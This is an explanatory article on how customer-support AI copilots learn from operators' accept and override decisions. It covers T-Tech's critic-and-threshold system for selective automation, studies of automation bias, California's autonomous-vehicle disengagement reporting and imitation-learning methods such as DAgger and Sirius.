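# Learning from human overrides: how AI copilots come to handle cases alone

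## From suggestions to partial automation

An AI copilot is a program that works alongside a person and suggests what to do next. In a customer support centre, it reads the customer chat and the operator's screen, then suggests a reply to send or a button to press. The operator, who remains responsible for the case, accepts or rejects this *proposal*. A rejection is an *override*, and whatever the operator does instead is the *correction*. The software stores each decision together with the situation in which the operator made it, so a few weeks of ordinary work can give a company thousands of examples of accepted and rejected proposals.

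A company can retrain the copilot on that record to improve its proposals. It can also use the record to identify which proposals the copilot could carry out without human review. Once the company allows this, the copilot handles part of the work alone and passes the rest to people.

### One request and what it leaves behind

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company T-Tech runs in a bank's support chat. Operators work in a business process management platform, which puts the chat, the customer's profile and guided procedures (step-by-step forms for jobs such as account checks or credit requests) on one screen. A language model trained on the operators' work predicts the next action on that screen.

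In one of their examples, with personal details masked, a customer wants to buy back an old phone number. The next action is to send a message asking whether the customer wants the number on an existing SIM or eSIM (a SIM built into the phone), or on a separate new SIM. The customer replies that it should replace an additional number on an existing eSIM. The screen now shows a form with an empty phone field, and the next two actions are to type in the old number and press "Next".

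Suppose a copilot is working on this request. The operator sees the question about the SIM before the customer does and, if it looks right, accepts it so that it is sent. If the profile already shows that the customer has only an eSIM, the operator might override the question and open the right procedure instead.

Either way, the system stores a state paired with an action. The state is what the operator could see, including the last 30 chat messages, the customer profile, the procedure in progress and any announcements about current incidents. Hand-written programs extract these items from the web page. The action is one of nine commands for writing to the customer, moving around the interface, filling in forms, and closing or transferring the chat. T-Tech masks personal details before training but keeps two phone numbers in the same session distinguishable, which matters when the request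 is to replace one with the other.

### Learning what to propose and when to act

T-Tech's *policy*, the model that picks the next action, learns what to propose from past operator behaviour and from corrections, which record what the operator did instead of following the model's proposal.

Knowing when to act without approval is a separate skill, and T-Tech gives it to a separate model. A *critic* takes the state and the proposal together and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of whether the proposal is correct. It learns from the accept and override decisions. The company then sets a *threshold*. Writing *s* for the state, *a* for the proposed action, *c* for the critic's score and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

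- if *c*(*s*, *a*) ≥ τ, the system carries out the action;
- otherwise it hands the decision to a person, which is a *deferral*.

With a threshold of 0.8, the question about the SIM would go straight to the customer if it scored 0.91 and to the operator if it scored 0.62.

A mediocre policy may still be fit to handle some cases alone if the critic can pick out its good proposals. But if the critic is useless, the company can't tell which proposals to trust, even when the policy is much better.

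*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles without review. Some researchers count steps instead, which can give a much higher figure. If a case has five steps that need the critic's approval, and each independently passes 90% of the time, only about 59% of cases finish without an operator. The *selective error rate* is the share of automated cases that are wrong. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the critic is reasonably accurate, lowers the error rate too.

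The idea of a model that may decline to answer predates language models. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work published in 1970. They treat accuracy and coverage as competing goals, and consider a model useless in practice if it nearly always answers but is often wrong, or if it is nearly always right but hardly ever answers. T-Tech's critic is close to what they call a dependent rejector, a component that uses the model's output to decide whether to let it through.

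### How T-Tech hands over control

T-Tech introduces automation in three stages: logging, *copilot mode* and *selective automation*. Selective automation consists of a calibration period and automation proper. Who carries out each kind of action changes over the course of these stages.

| Phase | Non-critical actions | Critical actions | Closing the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Operator | Operator | Operator |
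| Copilot mode | System | Operator approves each one | Operator approves |
| Calibration | System | System above the threshold, operator below it | Operator approves |
| Automation | System | System above the threshold, operator below it | System, or operator until closures prove reliable |

During logging, T-Tech records its operators at work, typically for a week or at least one business cycle, while the system makes no suggestions. T-Tech then trains the first policy to imitate the operators.

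In copilot mode the policy starts making proposals. Most of what an operator does in the interface, such as switching between screens, has no effect on the customer or the bank, and Borovkov and colleagues call these actions non-critical. Sending a message or ending the conversation does have an effect, so it is critical. In the phone number request, opening the procedure would be non-critical and asking the customer the question would be critical. Some clicks evidently count as critical too, since the acceptance figures for critical proposals include clicks and chat transfers. Letting the system perform the non-critical steps speeds up the work, but operators then judge only the critical ones.

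After an override, the operator works in the interface up to and including the next critical action, and then control returns to the model. For example, an operator who rejected the question about the SIM might open the procedure, check that the old number is free and write a different message, after which the system resumes from the updated screen. Deferrals in the later stages work in much the same way, with the operator settling the doubtful step before the system resumes. This lets one operator look after several conversations at once and step in only where the critic's score is low.

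Before calibration begins, T-Tech chooses a threshold using copilot decisions that it kept out of the critic's training. It must choose one at which operators would have accepted more than a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions the critic would approve. A 90% target still allows almost one in ten executed actions to be ones an operator would have overridden. The target also measures agreement with operators, which is not quite the same as correctness, since T-Tech's study of rejections found that operators often override acceptable proposals.

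T-Tech then tests the threshold on live traffic during calibration. The system carries out the actions that the critic approves, but an operator always reviews the final step. The operator either confirms that the case can close, or refuses and repairs earlier mistakes. T-Tech adjusts the threshold based on how often operators refuse and how often they have to make repairs. The final review can't prevent those earlier mistakes, because any message that the critic approved has already reached the customer.

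In the automation phase, whole conversations can run without an operator. T-Tech says that a new process reaches selective automation within two weeks, and in its trials the system completed 45% of sessions alone. The paper is less clear about which actions the system may take alone. In the main description, the system carries out critical actions, including sending messages, without an operator if the critic approves them. But the paper's ethical statement requires explicit human approval for high-risk actions, such as sending messages. The two passages are hard to reconcile. The 45% figure fits the main description better, because a support chat in which every message needs approval could rarely finish without an operator.

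Not all traffic has to move through the phases at the same time, either. T-Tech divides its cases into *slices* by type of issue and trains a policy and a critic for each. A slice with too few examples for a dependable critic stays in copilot mode.

### Full automation, scripts and pure assistants

Under full automation, a person cannot step in and change how a case is handled. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI systems on five levels by what the user still has to do. It places products sold as copilots at level 1, where the user runs the work and the software helps on request. At level 4, the user only approves consequential actions and clears obstacles. At level 5, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

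On this scale, T-Tech's copilot mode is closer to level 4 than to level 1, despite its name. Selective automation doesn't fit any one level, because the critic's score determines the operator's role at each critical step. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable a system is. T-Tech's system supports this view, since the same policy can work with approval or alone, and changing only the threshold changes how much it does alone.

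Robotic process automation, the older way to automate this sort of office work, replays a sequence of clicks and entries that a programmer has written in advance. According to *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in AI workflows, such scripts fail at small deviations such as a moved button or a renamed form field. When the interface stays the same, though, a script can outperform an AI agent. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues built a script and a language-model agent to fetch breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal. They ran each twice, a week apart, on the same 69 patients. The script made the right decision 98.90% of the time and the agent 96.49%. The script took 16 seconds per patient, compared with 207 for the agent, and cost about a sixth as much per report. Unlike T-Tech's policy, their agent had not learned from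 operators' records, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a stable, well-defined task may need no learning at all. T-Tech also keeps rule-based procedures as a fallback for when the model gets stuck in a loop or strays from the expected process.

Scripts and selective automation also differ in how a case reaches a person. T-Tech's earlier rule-based chatbot led customers through prepared dialogues and passed them to an operator when they pressed an "issue not resolved" button or asked for a human, so the customer had to notice the failure. In selective automation, a critic can trigger the handover before the system takes a doubtful action.

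Many copilots never act alone. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one at Alibaba in a four-week experiment with 5,940 support operators, about half of whom had access to it. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which only the operator could see. Operators could send a suggestion with a single click, edit it or ignore it, and they used suggestions in about 21.5% of chats. An ignored suggestion is less informative than an override, because the operator may have judged it wrong or may never have read it.

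*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that collected far more explicit feedback from 40 operators on over 5,000 cases. The operators chose between two candidate replies, recorded whether they had used one and why, and marked which reference documents were relevant and what was missing. Airbnb used this feedback to cut its retraining cycle from three months to weeks. The feedback serves only to improve the system's suggestions. The system never answers a customer without an operator, so it needs no threshold for deciding when to do so.

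### What the operator's review was doing

Higher coverage saves operators time because they don't have to open the cases that the system finishes alone. In T-Tech's trial, operators' active time per customer was 39% lower than with all-human service. Companies use the saved time differently. T-Tech says it wants to serve a growing number of customers rather than cut staff. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 21% said that their organisations had reduced human staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce.

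Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person in the loop is there to prevent harm and authorise consequential actions, and that the same person's decisions can also serve as training data. Automating a case removes both the operator's check and the training data it could provide.

In copilot mode, an operator gives a verdict on every critical proposal. If the system instead completes 45% of 1,000 support sessions alone, 450 sessions yield no verdict, including any that it got wrong. The other 550 are not a representative sample, because they contain the steps that the critic scored low. This is *selective feedback*: humans label only the cases that the system defers, unless the company makes a point of checking others. A mistake that the critic scores high therefore reaches the customer and never enters the record from which the next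 version will learn. T-Tech monitors satisfaction scores, which may indicate a problem, but a low score does not identify the step that caused it.

Mitchell and colleagues expect the remaining reviews to get worse too, because a tired or disengaged reviewer approves quickly and retraining then treats the approval as a sign of success. They describe this loop as a possibility in a position paper and have not measured it.

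When a quality indicator for one slice of T-Tech's traffic crosses its alarm level, the company returns that slice to copilot mode, where operators approve each critical action. Their decisions provide new labels, and T-Tech retrains the policy and the critic on them before it lets the system act alone on that slice again.

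## What an override reveals about an error

T-Tech retrains its models on what operators accept and override. When it reviewed the overrides to find out why operators had made them, it estimated that more than a third were of acceptable proposals. The simplest reading of the record, that accepted proposals were right and overridden ones wrong, would count those acceptable proposals as errors.

### Why operators reject proposals

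Over four days of copilot mode, operators rejected 9,370 of the model's proposals. Borovkov and colleagues used simple rules to sort these rejections into seven groups, according to what the model had proposed and what the operator did instead. In the largest group, with 2,065 rejections, the model proposed a template message and the operator took some other action in the interface. In another 1,899 cases, the model proposed closing the chat and the operator kept working. In the smallest group, with 363 rejections, the model proposed a click and the operator wrote to the customer.

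Annotators then read 100 randomly chosen rejections from each group, 700 in all. For each one, they looked at the full state, the proposal and the operator's own action, noted why the operator had rejected the proposal, and gave the case a category. T-Tech merged the categories into four broad causes and scaled each group's results up to the group's full size.

| Cause of the rejection | Estimated share | Typical cases |
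|---|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% | Wrong screen or procedure, closing the chat too early, answering only one of several questions |
| Acceptable proposal | 37.2% | Operator softens the wording, makes an optional check or takes another permitted route |
| Limits of the environment | 6.9% | Customer sends an image, case needs a phone call, logs miss a form |
| Other | 12.7% | Rare patterns that fit no stable category |

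In the phone number request, one operator might reject the question about the SIM because it sounds curt, and another because the customer has only an eSIM. The log records both only as rejections. T-Tech thinks this noise is one reason preference training on rejections made its policy worse.

The percentages are approximate. Each annotated case represents about 21 rejections in the largest group and fewer than four in the smallest. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives the two biggest shares a sampling margin of about four percentage points either way, so the gap between model errors and acceptable proposals could be due to chance.

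The annotators' judgement adds uncertainty that no such calculation covers. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed on a cause, and preference can be hard to tell from error. For example, experienced operators may have a good reason for making an "optional" check.

The "model error" category may also include errors caused by missing input. The software that assembles the model's input has to trim long sessions, and T-Tech's inspection suggested that lost messages or missing history could explain up to about 26% of rejections. At that upper end, missing input would account for more than half of the errors attributed to the model.

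### Working back from overrides to errors

T-Tech's study covers only rejections, so it can't show how many wrong proposals operators accepted. Both kinds of mistake fit into one short formula. Let *e* be the true error rate, meaning the share of proposals that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of wrong proposals that operators catch and override, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they override anyway. The override rate *o* is then:

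*o* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The term *e*·*d* counts errors that operators caught, and (1 − *e*)·*f* counts correct proposals that they rejected. Suppose that 10% of proposals are wrong, that operators catch 70% of those, and that they override 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct proposals | 45 | 855 | 900 |
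| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 11.5%, close to the true error rate of 10%. But 45 of the 115 overrides, or 39%, were applied to correct proposals, and 30 of the 885 accepted proposals, or 3.4%, are wrong. Even a small *f* produces many overrides of correct proposals because there are nine times as many correct proposals as wrong ones.

The override rate can also fall while the service gets worse. If operators in this example caught only 40% of the errors, the rate would drop from 11.5% to 8.5%. A manager might conclude that the model had improved, although the number of wrong proposals getting through had doubled from 30 to 60.

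Rearranging the formula gives the error rate as *e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), provided that *d* and *f* differ, but an ordinary log contains only the override rate, *o*. In one week at T-Tech, operators accepted 91.7% of proposed chat transfers, about 87% of clicks and 85% of chat closures, but only 51% of messages, an override rate of 49%. If operators catch 90% of bad messages, the model could be getting 40% of its messages wrong while operators reject 22% of the good ones, or getting 20% wrong while they reject 39% of the good ones. A model that writes bad messages needs retraining, but one whose good messages keep getting small changes may only need an edit button that doesn't count as a rejection.

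To estimate *d* and *f*, a company needs some proposals whose correctness it knows independently of the operator's decision. It can have someone else judge a sample, or it can plant wrong advice, as several experimenters have done.

### Accepting wrong advice

People often miss errors in a machine's output that they might have caught in their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias lowers *d* in the formula.

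Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both *d* and *f* in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value above it for a given year and type of emission, presented as an AI's output, and the worker had to mark the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values by hand and knew the right answers. They used the first three tables to test the effect of first impressions and scored the workers on the other seven, four of which had a wrong value.

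How many errors the workers caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

- They caught 82% of misspelt numbers, such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table.
- They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions.

One correct value, from a BlackBerry report, looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly, so *f* for that item was 79%. A single pair of values for *d* and *f* can therefore hide large differences between items. Support-centre operators, for example, may be good at spotting a wrong name but poor at spotting a misapplied refund rule.

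Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They rejected fewer values than the others, so they missed more errors but also left more correct values alone. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the regression analysis). The extra effort lowered both *d* and *f*. Rejecting a message also makes extra work for T-Tech's operators, who then have to do the step themselves. Some of their acceptances may reflect a wish to avoid that work as well as the quality of the proposal.

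The workers' attitudes mattered more than a bonus. Workers who had said they were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. Offering a bonus to the best tenth of workers made no clear difference, and neither did showing workers three wrong values at the start. So an override rate can change when different people are on shift, even if the model stays the same.

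Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't tell whether workers missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because the task was hard. Many of the workers who missed a rule-based error might have made the same mistake alone.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

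Blinded reviewers gave the physicians who received bad advice on three of six cases an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of the first group's cases and 90.5% of the second's. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with bad advice was probably larger. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from help that the first group didn't get.

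Experimenters can isolate the harm better if people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design with participants from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public. It counted automation bias only when someone switched from their own identification to a wrong one that the AI recommended. The rate was 9.0% in the West Point sample and 3.9% in the public sample. In both samples, participants discounted correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice, so a high *f* may be as common a problem as a low *d*. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases, even though the AI improved overall performance.

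It is uncertain how far these figures apply to paid operators. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Support operators are like those experts because they know the procedures and are responsible for the result. The physicians were also experts, but their patients were fictitious.

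The way a system presents its advice can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. Three of the six recommendations again contained errors, but this time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A support copilot could similarly show its critic's score to operators, though they might then check answers with a green light less carefully.

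### Disengagements in self-driving tests

A test driver who takes control from a self-driving car is also overriding a machine. California calls this a disengagement. From 2014 the state required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements and miles driven every year. It is easy to mistake miles per disengagement for a safety score.

The formula shows why that goes wrong. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt has a high *f* and looks worse than a company whose drivers wait. Testing on quiet roads lowers *e* even if the software hasn't improved. Drivers who miss dangerous behaviour lower *d*, which improves the score.

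The California Department of Motor Vehicles noted in its last annual release of disengagement reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. They left out cars operating under deployment permits, so a company stopped reporting disengagements for a service once it moved from testing to deployment.

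California has now abandoned the measure. On April 28, 2026, it adopted new rules, some effective immediately and others in phases, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old reports had included precautionary and routine takeovers, and stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure.

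Under the new rules, companies report several kinds of event, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out:

- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure
- immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking, which means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more
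- crashes and total miles driven

Companies must report hard braking only during testing, while the other requirements also apply to cars with a deployment permit. Hard braking has the advantage of not depending on a test driver's decision to intervene.

The rule on takeovers counts human overrides as evidence only when they are caused by a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This should exclude many cautious takeovers, but it might also exclude some useful ones. For example, a driver may step in when software with no obvious fault misjudges a cyclist, and it isn't clear that every manufacturer would report that as a system failure.

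### What only the operator knows

Some overrides are correct because of information the system can't access. The operator may have looked at a photograph that a text-only model can't process, spoken to the customer by phone, or heard about an incident that nobody has entered on the platform. T-Tech counts these cases among the 6.9% it attributes to limits of the environment.

Suppose a customer writes that a card payment failed, and the model proposes checking the card's spending limit. The operator, who has just heard from a colleague that the payment service is down, overrides the proposal and tells the customer to try again in an hour. The correction is right, but checking the limit was a sensible proposal given only what was on the screen.

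The proposal was reasonable if the company is judging how well the model uses its information. But the customer would have received useless help, so the proposal counts as an error when the company is deciding whether to let the system handle such requests alone. The error rate *e* has to use this stricter definition when it informs that decision.

More data of the same kind won't help if the model can't see what the operator knew. Suppose 100 stored cases look identical to the model, and the operator accepted its suggestion in 90 but overrode it in the 10 where they knew about an outage. A critic that had learned perfectly from this record would score every case at about 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would act alone on all 100, including the 10 in which an operator would have stopped it. The policy can't tell from these states when the operator's correction applies either, so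 it might learn to mention an outage on a normal day.

Borovkov and colleagues treat such cases as a limit on what can be safely automated. They recommend explicit lists of situations the system must leave to people, along with fallback procedures and, in time, models that can handle more than text. The company can also give the system some of the operator's knowledge. If someone adds the outage to the incident announcements the model already reads, the next case will look different from an ordinary failed payment. But the company first has to find out which fact was missing, and an override alone doesn't record it.

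### Asking operators for more detail

T-Tech suggests replacing the choice between accept and reject with graded labels: acceptable, acceptable with minor edits, incorrect, missing a verification step, or on the wrong route through the procedure. It also suggests standard codes for the reason behind a rejection, which would separate a change of tone from a real mistake. Another code could mark cases where the operator relied on outside information. T-Tech has not yet reported results from such labels.

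In the live pilot by Zhao and colleagues, Airbnb asked operators for more than an override. Each of the 40 operators annotated about 11 cases a day for preference (graded from slightly to significantly better), adoption, document relevance and missing knowledge. Missing knowledge meant policies or working practices that the operator had needed and the system had not supplied, which an override alone would not record. An operator who knew about a special refund policy could point to it, and Airbnb could then train the system to retrieve it.

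In a timing test, each of the four kinds of feedback took a median of between one and two minutes. Those medians add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day at 11 cases. Airbnb found that the annotating operators remained about as productive as their colleagues, but they worked in a channel where customers could wait hours for a reply, which leaves more time for annotation than live chat does.

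To measure the quality of the feedback, Airbnb had human reviewers and a language model compare each annotation with what the operator actually sent to the customer. For example, an operator who marked reply A as better and then sent reply B had contradicted their own annotation. Agreement was higher for annotations made during live work than under Airbnb's earlier method, in which people annotated old logs and simulated cases offline. It rose from 63.5% to 83.2% for preference, from 72.1% to 77.5% for adoption and from 43.6% to 92.3% for relevance. Airbnb had no offline figure for missing knowledge. Because these numbers measure consistency rather than truth, an annotation would still count as agreeing if the operator misunderstood a policy, marked the wrong document as relevant and sent a reply based on it.

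Airbnb compared operators' immediate annotations with annotations made after the interaction in about 2,000 cases. The delay made little difference to preference, adoption or relevance. For missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% with immediate annotation and 63.9% with delayed, perhaps because operators forget which facts they relied on. But much of that gap comes from the language model's agreement scores, which differed by 18.5 percentage points between the two conditions, compared with 6.5 for the human reviewers' scores. Airbnb recommends asking about missing knowledge immediately where the reply deadline allows it, and asking about the rest after the reply.

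That arrangement may also keep operators willing to override. Beck and colleagues found that people reject less when rejecting means extra work, so a form that appears only after a rejection could push operators towards accepting. They suggest having one group judge the proposals and another supply the corrections. A company could also ask the same short question after acceptances and rejections, so that neither choice is quicker.

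Even detailed feedback needs cleaning before a company trains on it. Airbnb used a language model to discard annotations that conflicted with the operator's reply or came with text that strayed from its instructions. This filter removed 14.3% of the examples for training the retrieval and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. Airbnb then compared training on the same batches with and without the filter. Filtering raised the share of relevant documents that the system found among its top 75 results from 67.0% to 70.8%. The overlap between the documents it cited and those a person would cite rose from 0.112 to 0.131. Helpfulness and factual correctness did not change significantly.

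Without the filter, retrieval and citation scores were the same as those from Airbnb's old offline annotations. Most of the advantage of live feedback on these two measures may therefore have come from removing the bad examples.

Airbnb also tested which operator preferences to train on. Training on replies that operators rated as clearly better raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that operators had also adopted gave a helpfulness score of 0.718 and raised the citation score to 0.137. The operators' decision to use a reply evidently carried information about its sources that their preference alone did not.

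## Training on the operator's correction

The simplest way to use a correction is to train the policy to do what the operator did in that state. T-Tech's first policy already learns this way from the logging phase. *Imitation learning* means learning a task from records of someone doing it. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains a model to predict the person's next action.

Training on the operator's correction is a good start in T-Tech's support chat. T-Tech's policy, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the logs, matched the operator's action 65.48% of the time. Borovkov and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models the same session data, along with written instructions. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro (a model from late 2025), matched the operator's action 32.93% of the time.

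### Why small errors compound

Logs mostly record operators doing the job properly, so they contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Suppose the policy opens the wrong procedure in the phone number request. The screen now shows a form that an experienced operator would rarely have open at that point. The policy has few examples to imitate there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

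Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, encountered this problem with video games. They trained a controller for Super Mario Bros. on the moves of a near-optimal planning program, which always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where the planner had never been, and stayed stuck there. More recordings of the planner didn't help, because it never got stuck. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by a human expert didn't help either.

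They also give a limit on how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a state the expert would reach. If each step costs at most 1, the policy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. *T* is squared because the policy has *T* chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow.

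For a task of 20 steps and an error rate of 2%, the limit is 20² × 0.02 = 8 extra mistakes. If the policy kept its error rate at 2% in every state it reached, and each error added only one mistake, the limit would be *T*ε, or 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

The 8 is an upper bound, and actual policies may do much better. Ross and colleagues cite a bad case from sequence prediction, in which the model must use its own previous output to predict the next one. The formula for that case gives 3.3 expected mistakes with these numbers, which is still about eight times 0.4.

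The limit of 0.4 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error rate ε is still 2% in the states that the policy itself reaches, where a policy trained only on logs may do much worse. The second is that a wrong action is easy to repair. The general limit is *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the copilot opens the wrong tab, the expert can fix it with a click or two, so *u* is small. It can be far larger if the copilot sends a customer the wrong instructions, because the expert can't take them back. With *u* = 20, the limit is 8 again.

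### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice in the states that the policy gets itself into:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the current policy do the task, with the expert choosing some of the actions if necessary, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
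4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the model read words one letter at a time and used each guess to help with the next. DAgger got 85.5% of the letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary imitation. The previous letter was only a small part of the input, so a wrong guess had little effect on the next one. In a support chat, one click can replace the whole screen, so recovery examples should be more valuable there.

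The proof behind DAgger assumes that the loss function is strongly convex, which isn't true when training a large neural network. For a system like T-Tech's, the theory explains why corrections should help but doesn't guarantee a particular error rate.

### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger needs an expert label for every state, and people are bad at supplying them. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of collecting labels from a human driver that make the labels worse. If the car records the driver's steering but doesn't respond to it, the driver gets no feedback and can't steer normally. If control switches back and forth between driver and policy, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may start to overcorrect.

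In the human-gated version, the driver watches and takes over when the car enters a state that looks unsafe. The driver then has sole control until handing it back, and the system adds only the driver's recovery actions to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 examples and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In the final test drives, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. They warn that these numbers are too small to show much. They also say the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react.

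Borovkov and colleagues call their procedure "DAgger-like" because operators correct the policy in states that it has reached. But T-Tech doesn't get a label for every state, because operators judge only the critical actions. If the policy opens the wrong procedure and then drafts a message based on it, the operator overrides the message, but the click that opened the procedure gets no label.

Supervisors don't explicitly judge most of a robot's steps. A supervisor who doesn't intervene may think the robot is doing well, may be waiting to see what happens, or may be looking elsewhere. The lack of an intervention is therefore only weak evidence that the supervisor approves of a step.

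### Weighting corrections and uncorrected steps

HG-DAgger leaves the uncorrected steps out of training. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), keeps most of them but gives them less weight. It sorts the data into four classes and changes how much each contributes to training. The first column of figures below is an invented example, and the other two follow from Sirius's rules.

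| Class of step | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Human intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, all other steps | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Interventions always make up half of the training mix, because they show what to do where the robot has trouble. The 15 robot steps before each intervention get zero weight in training. Those steps take about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time in the experiments, so they probably include the robot's mistake.

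Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, such as inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, its policies had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. Results got worse when they removed the special treatment of any one class, or when interventions made up much more or much less than half of the mix. When storage was limited, discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked best. In one task, keeping 500 of more than 3,000 runs worked at least as well as keeping them all.

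The two-second rule may miss many mistakes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. The robot's immediate action was about as good in the states where people took over as in the states where they didn't, but takeovers tended to happen after progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. The action that caused the trouble may therefore come well before the 15 steps that Sirius discards, in which case Sirius would train on it as if the supervisor had approved it. *MILE* (2025) instead uses a model of when people intervene to estimate what an intervention, or the lack of one, implies about the right action, rather than treating uncorrected actions as direct examples.

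Corrections can also be poor examples. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people acted less effectively during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations. The problem was severe in *ROVE* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot from XPENG Robotics that an operator controls with whole-body motion capture. Operators who took over often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adjusted to its posture. A policy trained to imitate these takeovers with HG-DAgger picked up the hesitation, and it did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone at both erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* got better results by estimating which actions led to progress and favouring those. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. This goes beyond imitation, as do the methods in the next section, which treat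 overrides as rewards or preferences.

Support operators may need time to understand a conversation that the policy has mishandled, much as robot operators have to match the robot's posture when they take over. If a support operator reopens the customer's profile just to catch up, a policy trained on that correction may learn to reopen it too.

### How T-Tech mixed logs and corrections

T-Tech collected corrections during one week of copilot use and added them to its ordinary logs in different proportions. It tested each resulting policy on ordinary logged cases and about 2,500 cases in which operators had overridden the policy.

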